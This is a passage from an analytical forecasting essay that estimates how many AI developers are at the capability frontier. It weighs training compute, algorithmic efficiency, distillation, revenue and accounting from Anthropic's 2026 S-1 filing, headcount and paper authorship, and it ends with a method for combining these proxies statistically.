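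Extra pretraining still appeared to improve capability. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its pretraining compute predicted. The Rosetta Stone scores show a similar result. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which should have added 0.39 units of capability, and the actual difference was 0.49. The compute term therefore remained a reasonable predictor, although the methods term changed much more.

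The case is also weaker evidence against counting chips than it first seems. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A developer's whole research budget may therefore be a better guide to capability than its largest training run. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining compute. Its prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 is hard to check because developers no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate these figures.

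### Compute rankings and capability rankings

Several developers have used large amounts of compute without leading. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total, but most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its rivals. xAI's Grok 4 took about five times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower. Second Thoughts attributes Meta's poor results to internal dysfunction and changes of leadership, which chip counts don't measure.

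Other developers have come close to the leaders with much less compute. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* informally estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. A hundredfold gap in compute should produce a lead of 18 points, or nearly 16 months, but open-weight models as a group were only about three months behind in late 2025. The lag was shorter than compute predicts partly because the leaders themselves moved away from very large runs.

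This table compares the five developers that have compute estimates for December 2025. The third column gives the lag behind OpenAI that the formula predicts from compute alone, and the fourth gives the lag on the ECI at the end of March 2026.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (thousands) | Predicted months behind | Actual months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
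| Anthropic | 1,190 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Meta | 996 | 1.9 | 22 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

The two rankings are similar. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.8. But if the orders had nothing to do with each other, a match at least this good would still happen about one time in 15. The correlation is also easy to change:

- If Google DeepMind had slightly more compute than OpenAI, which is about 40% likely, it falls to 0.6.
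- If we wait until 8 April, when Meta released Muse Spark, and leave the other scores as they were, it rises to 0.9.
- With the ECI scores of August 2026, when Anthropic led, it is 0.7.

The five data points show that more compute doesn't guarantee a better model, since Anthropic was ahead of Google DeepMind with three quarters as many chips. But they can't give a useful estimate of b or d, because compute varies only 2.8-fold across them. That range predicts a spread of about 4 ECI points, and the 90% interval for a single score is often wider. The sample is also selective, because it leaves out Moonshot and Alibaba, which both scored higher than Google DeepMind in August. Some of the correlation may also exist because developers with good models find it easier to raise money for chips.

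Compute predicts capability better over wider gaps. Applied to spending on final training runs, the formula puts MiniMax about 11 points behind OpenAI and Z.ai about 12. In August 2026 they were 14 and 10 points behind, so the formula was roughly right about the size of the gap but put the two companies in the wrong order. The spending is from 2024 and 2025, so the close match may be partly luck. A forecaster can reasonably use compute to judge whether a developer is within reach of the frontier, but not to rank the developers that are.

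### How long a follower takes to catch up

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. It can match the leader's present model once methods have become ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, that takes

t = ln(10) / ln(r) years

| Yearly improvement | Years to match | Years if the follower's compute also triples each year | Source of the rate | Uncertainty in the rate |
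|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.0 | Ho and colleagues | 1.5 to 64 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 to 50 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | MIRI, median | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | MIRI, weighted mean | Same |

The first rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The rate leaves out post-training, so it is probably too low for today's models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

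The 6-fold rate comes from using b to subtract the effect of compute from each frontier model's ECI score and measuring how fast the remainder rose. The result is sensitive to b. Estimating b from the first two generations of Llama models gives a rate of 4- or 5-fold a year, but estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the source of the two fastest rates. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far and fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60-fold. Each line rests on only two to eight models, and the 30,000-fold result comes from a single capability level. A commenter on the full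 post objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 make later progress look faster. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B reduced the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The same commenter predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

For a follower, the relevant rate should include everything that reduces the compute needed to match a level someone else has already reached, such as post-training and learning from the leader's model. That favours the higher estimates, but they may be inflated because developers tune later models to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use less compute in training and more for each answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, a follower would catch up in one year, with a range from seven months to more than three years.

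The frontier's rise of 14 ECI points a year gives a rough check. Compute alone would have to grow 33-fold a year to produce it. If training compute grew three- or fourfold a year, better methods supplied the remaining factor of 8 to 11. If compute for the largest runs grew more slowly, methods contributed more.

But after a year, the leader will have improved too. If both developers' compute and methods improve at the same rate, the follower stays about 9 points behind. The catch-up time is therefore a persistent lag, and the follower closes the gap only if its compute grows faster than the leader's or it finds better methods.

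The calculation also assumes that the follower gets each improvement immediately. If methods take six months to spread, a follower whose compute stays the same needs six more months to catch up. The delay adds less time if the follower's compute is growing, and more if some methods never spread. Mertens and colleagues compared the first model in their data to pass a low MMLU-Pro threshold with a much smaller one that passed it later, and found that shared progress and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to the saving in compute. If the follower gets only the shared half of the improvement and its compute stays the same, the catch-up time doubles, to two years if the yearly improvement is 10-fold. This is a pessimistic case, since the follower can also make its own discoveries.

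### Why compute may come to matter more

The strongest reason to expect larger gaps is that AI systems are starting to do AI research. Until now, a developer with ten times the compute has still needed people to think of the experiments. If models do that work too, more compute also means more researchers, and compute starts to affect d as well as the training run. If the leader's methods improve 12-fold a year and the follower's 6-fold, the leader gains an extra 2.8 points every year, in addition to any gain from its larger training runs.

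Early signs of this include the recent acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If Anthropic kept gaining 29 points a year while a rival gained 14, its lead would grow by 15 points in a year, which is more than it would get from having ten times the rival's compute. But competitors get part of this benefit, because Anthropic sells them the tools. According to Second Thoughts, several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Claude to its own products.

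Some methods also work better at larger scale, so a leader with ten times a follower's compute would gain more from them even if nothing were secret. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. However, the experiment used tiny models, so applying its result to runs hundreds of millions of times larger is a long extrapolation.

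But followers haven't fallen far behind so far. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models trail by only four months. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to be four months behind, its compute and methods together would have to improve 1,000-fold a year. That is hard to believe, so these developers must have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, do better on benchmarks than in real use, or have some other way to catch up.

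One such way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capability, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A developer can distil its own large models, or distil a rival's by sending it many questions and training on the answers. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same on a smaller scale. The evidence about Z.ai is much weaker. Its GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

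Distillation makes compute a poorer predictor of capability because the compute spent on the stronger model doesn't appear in the follower's total. It also gives leaders a reason to restrict access. A follower can't distil a model it can't query, so if a leader keeps its best model internal for three months, anyone relying on distillation must start three months later.

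## Revenue, spending and staff as evidence

Revenue, spending and staff numbers are less direct evidence of capability than compute is, but outsiders can sometimes see them more clearly. Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Forecasters can now use the filing to check earlier leaks and estimates of the company's finances.

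### What revenue can show

People generally pay for a model because it is useful to them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can tune a model to a public test, but would struggle to keep thousands of businesses paying for a model that did their work badly. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

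However, revenue is price multiplied by usage, and either can change while capability stays the same. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter figure. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown.

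thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions several other possible causes, including customers' dislike of recent Claude Opus models, data-retention terms that came with Claude Fable, the strength of GPT-6 Astra and a seasonal dip. On this reading, revenue may have detected a practical weakness that benchmarks missed, since Anthropic led the ECI in August. But it would be a mistake to infer that Anthropic's research had slowed. ETV Bharat reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

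Supply limits revenue too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in the filing that demand exceeds what its chips can serve. Its revenue therefore partly measures its compute, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent evidence will be overconfident.

Revenue also tends to jump when models become good enough for a new kind of work. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022 and that its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. It suggests that coding agents crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Near such a threshold, a small lead in capability can produce a very large lead in revenue.

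### What revenue misses

A model that a developer keeps internal earns nothing from customers, however capable it is. Forecasters therefore can't use revenue to detect the unreleased models that are also missing from published tests.

Revenue also understates the capability of developers that charge little or give their models away. In August 2026, Moonshot was third on the ECI, about 5 points and less than five months behind Anthropic. Yet You and Bye put the annual revenue of every specialised model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including Moonshot, below $1 billion at last report. Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July, more than 65 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A forecast based on revenue would have missed that two of the four developers within six months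 of the frontier in August were Chinese.

Revenue is also hard to attribute when a developer is part of a larger company. Google sells Gemini through its cloud business, its consumer subscriptions and products that make money from advertising, so no single revenue figure corresponds to Google DeepMind's models. Todd's revenue chart omits Gemini for this reason or a similar one. If a total for "frontier revenue" leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, shares of it are only shares of the visible revenue.

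Even when a parent company reports its AI revenue separately, the figure can be misleading. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $37 billion a year, whereas xAI earned less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX could soon report very large AI revenue that reflects demand for a rival's models.

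### Revenue as money for compute

Revenue can also predict future capability because it pays for the next round of chips. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for the compute that produces better AI.

So far, investors have mattered more than customers as a source of money. From the start of 2023 to June 2026, Anthropic booked about $21.3 billion of revenue, the sum of the yearly figures in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By then it had raised $141.1 billion of capital, more than six times as much, and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. Revenue probably helps them pay for it mainly by persuading investors and lenders that revenue will keep growing.

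Revenue doesn't convert into compute at a stable ratio either. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Applying the first ratio to the later quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion gives a compute bill of $29 billion, but the actual bill was about $5.6 billion.

### Run rate and booked revenue

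Press reports usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Accounts give booked revenue, which is what the company earned over the whole period. For a company whose revenue grows g-fold in a year at a steady pace,

booked revenue / year-end run rate = (1 − 1/g) / ln(g)

A company whose revenue triples over a year books 61% of its year-end run rate that year, while one whose revenue grows ninefold books only 40%, because more of its growth comes late in the year. The faster-growing company therefore looks bigger relative to its rivals when they are compared by run rate than by booked revenue.

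Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, and it booked $4.59 billion in revenue that year. That is 51% of the year-end run rate, compared with the formula's 40%, because growth came somewhat earlier in the year than the formula assumes. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that this figure comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The two companies' combined run rate was $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to You and Bye. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI.

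| Basis | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, 2025 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 26% |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | 21 | 9 | 30% |
| Run rate, July–August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 62% |

Using the run rate instead of booked revenue raises Anthropic's share for 2025 by four percentage points. The date of the figures matters much more, because a forecaster in August who used the last full year of accounts would have ranked the two companies in the wrong order.

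A run rate also assumes that revenue will continue at its recent pace. Subscriptions usually renew, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and can cut back at any time. The investor-research site Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them could noticeably reduce the run rate even if Anthropic's models stayed the same.

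### Sales through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, and Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models. As You and Bye explain, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays in these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part that Microsoft passes on.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company, which keeps $30. Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, while OpenAI would book $70 of revenue for the same sale. Both would have $70 left, but Anthropic would appear to have sold 43% more.

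The filing puts an upper limit on this effect. Anthropic records its partners' fees under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had 85% of its revenue left after the costs of serving customers, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The fees were therefore at most 19% of revenue, even if Anthropic spent nothing on marketing. Subtracting 19% from its July run rate leaves about $53 billion, which lowers its share of the two companies' combined total from 62% to 57%.

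The alternative is to add the money that OpenAI's cloud partner keeps to OpenAI's revenue. This could make a bigger difference, because the smaller OpenAI's cut is, the more customers spend per dollar it books. If its cut were a fifth, for example, $1 billion of booked revenue would represent $5 billion of sales. OpenAI would then match Anthropic if about $6 billion of its $40 billion came from sales through the partner.

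The right correction depends on the question. Customer spending is the better measure of demand for a developer's models, so a forecaster estimating demand should count both companies' sales at full value. To estimate how much money a developer has for compute, the forecaster should subtract partner fees from both companies' sales.

The date Anthropic overtook OpenAI also depends on the accounting. In early 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year if their revenues kept growing 10-fold and 3.4-fold a year, respectively. At the end of March the two had a combined run rate of around $55 billion, of which Anthropic had at least $27 billion, so they were roughly level. If partner fees are subtracted, Anthropic could still have been several billion dollars behind. By the end of July it was ahead on both measures. A forecasting question about which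 company has more revenue should specify the accounting method, because a close result could otherwise resolve either way.

### Testing the earlier estimates

This table compares four outside figures for Anthropic with the figures it later filed. CNA reports the filed revenue for 2025, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal on compute, and Financial Express covers the third quarter of 2026.

| Quantity | Earlier figure, $ billion | Filed figure, $ billion | Filed figure higher by |
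|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.59 | 2% |
| Compute spending, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7% |
| Total operating expenses, 2025 | 9.7 | 12.65 | 30% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 | 1% |

The revenue figures were very accurate, but this was an easy test. The Information reported the $4.5 billion, a company projection, in December 2025, when the year was almost over. The $16.8 billion reached the press after the quarter had ended. Both were leaked company figures, so their accuracy shows that the leaks were good but is little evidence of how well an outsider could have estimated the revenue without them.

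Different definitions may explain part of the 7% difference in compute spending. The $6.8 billion was for cloud computing, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure category also includes data centre rent, equipment leases and electricity.

The estimate of total expenses was the least accurate. Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to projected revenue of $4.5 billion and expected the result to be close to the final figure. But the projected loss was an EBITDA figure, which excludes depreciation and often, in practice, stock-based pay. Anthropic's filed operating loss was $8.06 billion. Anthropic itself also described the projection as optimistic. Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses would have put compute's share at 70%, whereas the filed figures put it at 58%.

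Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 is almost twice the revenue it booked that year, but the two figures are consistent because revenue was growing by nearly half each quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.05 billion for the last quarter, or $8.2 billion annualized. At that growth rate, December's revenue alone, multiplied by twelve, would have been a little over $9 billion.

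Later run rates are also consistent with booked revenue. You and Bye report that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, to at least $27 billion. Understanding AI (2026) gives booked revenue of $4.7 billion for that quarter and $11.6 billion for the next, or $19 billion and $46 billion at annual rates. A run rate in the high $20 billions at the end of March falls between those two annual rates.

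The July run rate of $65 billion was also about right, but it could not show that growth was about to slow. It implies revenue of $5.4 billion a month. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so if July brought in $5.4 billion, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each, which means growth had almost stopped. A forecaster who extended the growth of early 2026 from the July run rate would have been far too high by September.

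### What the filing changes about the chip estimates

A comparison of 2025 cloud bills suggested that Anthropic had about 0.73 million H100e at the end of the year, far below the 1.19 million from OpenAI's memo. A late rise in Anthropic's spending that year could explain the gap.

The filing supports that explanation. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $14.4 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, a rise of 329%. Spending in those months of 2025 was therefore about $4.4 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion of that year's total for the last quarter, compared with about $2.1 billion for the third. If spending kept growing at that pace until 31 December, it had reached an annual rate of about $14 billion by then. That is 57% of OpenAI's estimated year-end rate, whereas Anthropic's cloud bill for the whole year was 42%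 of OpenAI's.

At OpenAI's prices, 57% would mean about 1.0 million H100e. The two methods now differ by less than a fifth, and Anthropic's cheaper chips could account for the rest. (The new figure still compares Anthropic's broader spending category with OpenAI's cloud bill, so it may be slightly too high.)

This supports Epoch AI's estimate indirectly. A direct test would need the number of chips or the power they draw, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published neither a breakdown by chip type nor any figures in gigawatts.

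### Serving customers and doing research

Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate how Anthropic's compute spending divides between serving customers and research:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
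| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the two periods, but the share of its compute that went to serving paying customers fell. At OpenAI, by contrast, research fell from about 74% of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Applying OpenAI's 2025 share to Anthropic would have given an estimate of $4.5 billion for research in the first half of 2026, which is at least a quarter too low. A forecaster who knows the split for one developer should therefore use a wide range for the others.

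The research figure still covers much more than training. It includes Anthropic staff's use of Claude, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 10–23% of research compute at three other developers. If Anthropic was within that range, its final runs accounted for between $0.6 and $1.4 billion of the $8.95 billion. Even with the filing, spending on final runs, which bears most directly on the next model, is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

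Anthropic also decides how to divide the cost of its compute among different uses, and it doesn't disclose its method. It treats its compute as one pool for all purposes. The same chips can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, so there is no single correct way to divide the cost.

Spending can also rise faster than compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to CNN Chile, about $5 billion of the third-quarter spending was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. If short-term capacity cost 50% more for the same chips, that $5 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought on a long-term contract, and an estimate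 of Anthropic's compute that assumed long-term rates for the whole bill would be about a fifth too high.

### How far one company's filing can be generalised

Anthropic's filing is good evidence that press leaks about Anthropic were accurate. It is weaker evidence about leaks from other private companies, although OpenAI's accounts offer a partial check. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is about the same as the $16.3 billion reported earlier for OpenAI's entire cloud bill. But OpenAI also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, and its payments to Microsoft may include things other than compute, so the match could be a coincidence.

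The filing provides almost no evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta. Epoch AI's estimates for them depend on how their parent companies divide their chips, and there is no leaked cloud bill for either that is comparable to Anthropic's. The estimates for Chinese developers come from other sources. The 7% error in the estimate of Anthropic's compute spending therefore doesn't justify narrowing the intervals for all the other developers.

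One company's accounts also can't show how concentrated the market is, because calculating a share requires the industry's total revenue. The research group Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimated that the whole generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, after removing double counting. Double counting is a serious risk because a customer's payment for Claude can appear in a cloud company's revenue as well as Anthropic's. On that estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic had a little over half the market, but the total is an outside estimate that hasn't been checked against any filing.

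### Headcount

Staff numbers look like a natural measure of research capacity. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year, which implies just under 2,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of staff in 2025, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind.

That ranking doesn't match the ranking by capability. In August 2026 Google DeepMind was six to eight months behind Anthropic on the ECI. A large staff may improve capability later, or many of DeepMind's people may work on scientific projects that the ECI doesn't measure.

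Headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whose numbers grow with the business. It also depends on how much work is done outside the unit being counted. Anthropic has to employ people to manage its contracts and computing systems, while Google DeepMind can rely on other parts of Google for some of that work. Market-research firms also often give higher numbers than press reports, so a forecaster who switches from one to the other can mistake the difference for growth.

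Staff numbers have also become a poor guide to the size of the business. In the year that Anthropic's headcount grew 2.7-fold, its revenue grew about 13-fold, raising revenue per employee from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic and OpenAI both earn more per employee than the major listed technology companies.

Job advertisements are more up to date than headcount figures. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements, which can show whether a company is hiring mainly for research or for sales. But one advertisement may lead to several hires or none, and companies tend to approach the most sought-after researchers directly. The archive also covers only two developers, so it can't show how talent is divided across the field.

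### When a few people matter most

If a small number of researchers produce most of the important ideas, headcount can be a very poor guide to a developer's research capability. For example, a hypothetical developer has 1,000 researchers, and its ten best each produce 5% of its research output. If five of those ten leave for a rival, the developer loses a quarter of its research output but only 0.5% of its headcount.

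Anthropic began this way in 2021, founded by former OpenAI researchers who had been a tiny part of that company's staff. By mid-2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue and was level with it or ahead on capability. However, this example was picked with hindsight. Many other researchers have left large developers without creating a serious competitor, and nobody could have identified this group as the exception from staff data alone.

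Counting moves between developers should in principle capture some of this. The usual measure, based on public career profiles, is the number of people who go from developer A to developer B divided by the number who go from B to A. But this ratio is misleading if the developers differ in size. Suppose A has 6,000 staff and B has 2,000, and 1% of each leave for the other. Sixty people go from A to B and twenty go from B to A. The three-to-one ratio makes B look far more attractive, although staff at both companies are equally likely to switch. Dividing each flow by the number of people who could have moved removes this bias.

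Even a corrected ratio gives every move equal weight, and people may update their profiles months late or not at all. Researchers on secret projects are especially likely to describe their jobs vaguely.

Researchers who change employers also spread capability in a way that moving chips doesn't. The old employer loses their future work but keeps the methods they developed, while the new employer gains both their work and whatever they remember. Suppose a new hire knows a training method that makes compute go 1.5 times as far. Based on the relationship between compute and ECI scores estimated from Meta's Llama models, the method would add 4 × ln(1.5), or about 1.6 points. That would reduce a follower's lag by about six weeks without making the leader's models worse.

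A steady flow of staff to the leading company can concentrate talent there while a few departures spread its methods elsewhere. Legal agreements and secrecy within the company slow that spread, and some methods depend on large teams or infrastructure that a departing employee can't bring along.

### Authorship of papers

Research papers list their authors and where those authors work, so they seem to offer a public record of who is doing the work. An analyst counting papers can give every institution on a paper full credit or divide the credit among the authors. If a paper has four authors from one developer and one from a university, the first method gives each institution one paper, while the second gives the developer 0.8 and the university 0.2. Full credit favours institutions that take a small part in many projects.

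Neither method can count work that developers don't publish. Companies have the strongest commercial reason to keep their most valuable training methods secret, as Anthropic showed when it redacted METR's report. If a developer stops publishing because its research has become more valuable, its share of papers falls just as its capability rises. Paper counts will therefore tend to overstate the capability of developers that release open models and detailed reports, relative to those that keep their methods secret.

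A paper also appears some time after its authors did the work, so the affiliations printed on it may be out of date. Author lists are more useful for finding out who worked on a particular model and checking later where those people have gone, which a total headcount can't show.

### When models do part of the research

Headcount is harder to interpret if researchers get different amounts of help from AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

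Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. Let p be the fraction of research time that goes on tasks AI can help with, and s the factor by which it speeds them up. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research overall goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. OpenAI's rising usage could also reflect researchers giving agents more tasks of little value.

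METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier is closer to what a forecaster needs. But Anthropic also had 2.7 times as many staff by then and was spending nearly five times as much on compute, so its models can't account for all of the doubling. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. METR concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

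Even a modest speed-up from AI can reverse a ranking of developers by staff numbers. A developer with 5,000 people who each get 1.5 times as much done has the equivalent of 7,500 people, more than a rival with 7,000 and no speed-up. The advantage won't last if the rival can buy an equally good model, but the first developer may be using a better one that it doesn't sell.

This help also uses compute, which Anthropic's accounts include in the $5.93 billion or more for training, research and internal use. As models do more of the research, how compute is divided will therefore become a better guide than headcount to who can do research.

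## Combining the evidence into a probability for each number of developers

Test scores, compute and revenue often give different estimates of how far behind a developer is. A forecaster can combine them by first estimating the probability that each developer is at the frontier, then using those probabilities to calculate how likely each possible number of frontier developers is.

### Weighting the proxies

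Suppose developer i has a capability θᵢ that nobody can observe. Each proxy j gives a reading

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where aⱼ is the proxy's bias, bⱼ converts capability into the proxy's units, and eᵢⱼ is random error. Once the forecaster has removed the bias and put two readings in the same units, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation σ:

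estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

standard deviation of the estimate = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In an invented example, test scores put a developer 4 months behind the leader, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months, and its compute suggests 2.5 months, with a standard deviation of 3. The test scores get four times the weight, so the combined estimate is (4 × 4 + 2.5) / 5, or 3.7 months, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the developer is within three months of the leader is 30%, compared with 25% using the test scores alone.

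Backtests by Pimpale and colleagues provide a rough basis for weighting the evidence. When they predicted benchmark scores, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points using their benchmark index, 8.0 using Elo, 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date. If the errors were independent, the weights would be 42% for the benchmark index, 30% for Elo, 19% for compute and 9% for release date. The models are old and the errors are surely correlated, so the order is more useful than the percentages.

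The same formula can combine Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. Applied to the logarithms of the estimates, it gives 1.70 million, with a 90% interval of about 1.36 to 2.13 million. Epoch AI uses the power estimate alone, because OpenAI disclosed its power directly and the spending method needs more assumptions.

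Overlapping errors reduce what a second proxy adds. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the weight on the first reading becomes

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to give the compute reading no weight, and the chance goes back to 25%.

### What the data cannot settle

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows each proxy's bias, but the forecaster can't estimate it from the proxies alone. If an open-weight model scores 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its true capability may be 157, or it may be 153 with 4 points of bias because the developer tuned the model to the benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks of the kind the developer tuned for wouldn't help, because both explanations would still fit the scores.

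The index has a milder version of this problem. The data can't determine its zero point or the size of its unit, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixes both by reference to one benchmark. That choice is harmless because it affects every developer alike, but it can't correct a bias that affects only some developers, which is the kind that changes the count.

Economists have a similar difficulty measuring economic growth. The United States has two estimates of GDP, one based on spending and the other on income, and they often diverge. *Improving GDP Measurement* (Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues, 2014) treats true growth as a latent variable and both estimates as noisy readings of it. The two estimates share about a quarter of their source data, so their errors are correlated. The errors may also depend on growth itself. Allowing for both leaves six unknown variances and covariances, but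 the data provide only five equations. The same figures could therefore come from a more volatile economy with larger errors that partly offset its swings, or from a calmer one with smaller errors.

Aruoba and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to make a judgement, such as assuming that the variance of true growth is 80% of the variance of the spending-based estimate. The other is to add a third indicator whose errors have a different source. They use the change in unemployment, which statisticians measure by surveying households, whereas much of the GDP data comes from businesses. Adding this indicator gives 82%, very close to the assumed 80%. Aruoba and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now uses the method for a series called GDPplus.

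It's easiest to see why a third indicator helps when all three errors are independent. The fraction of the first indicator's variance that reflects the truth is then

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

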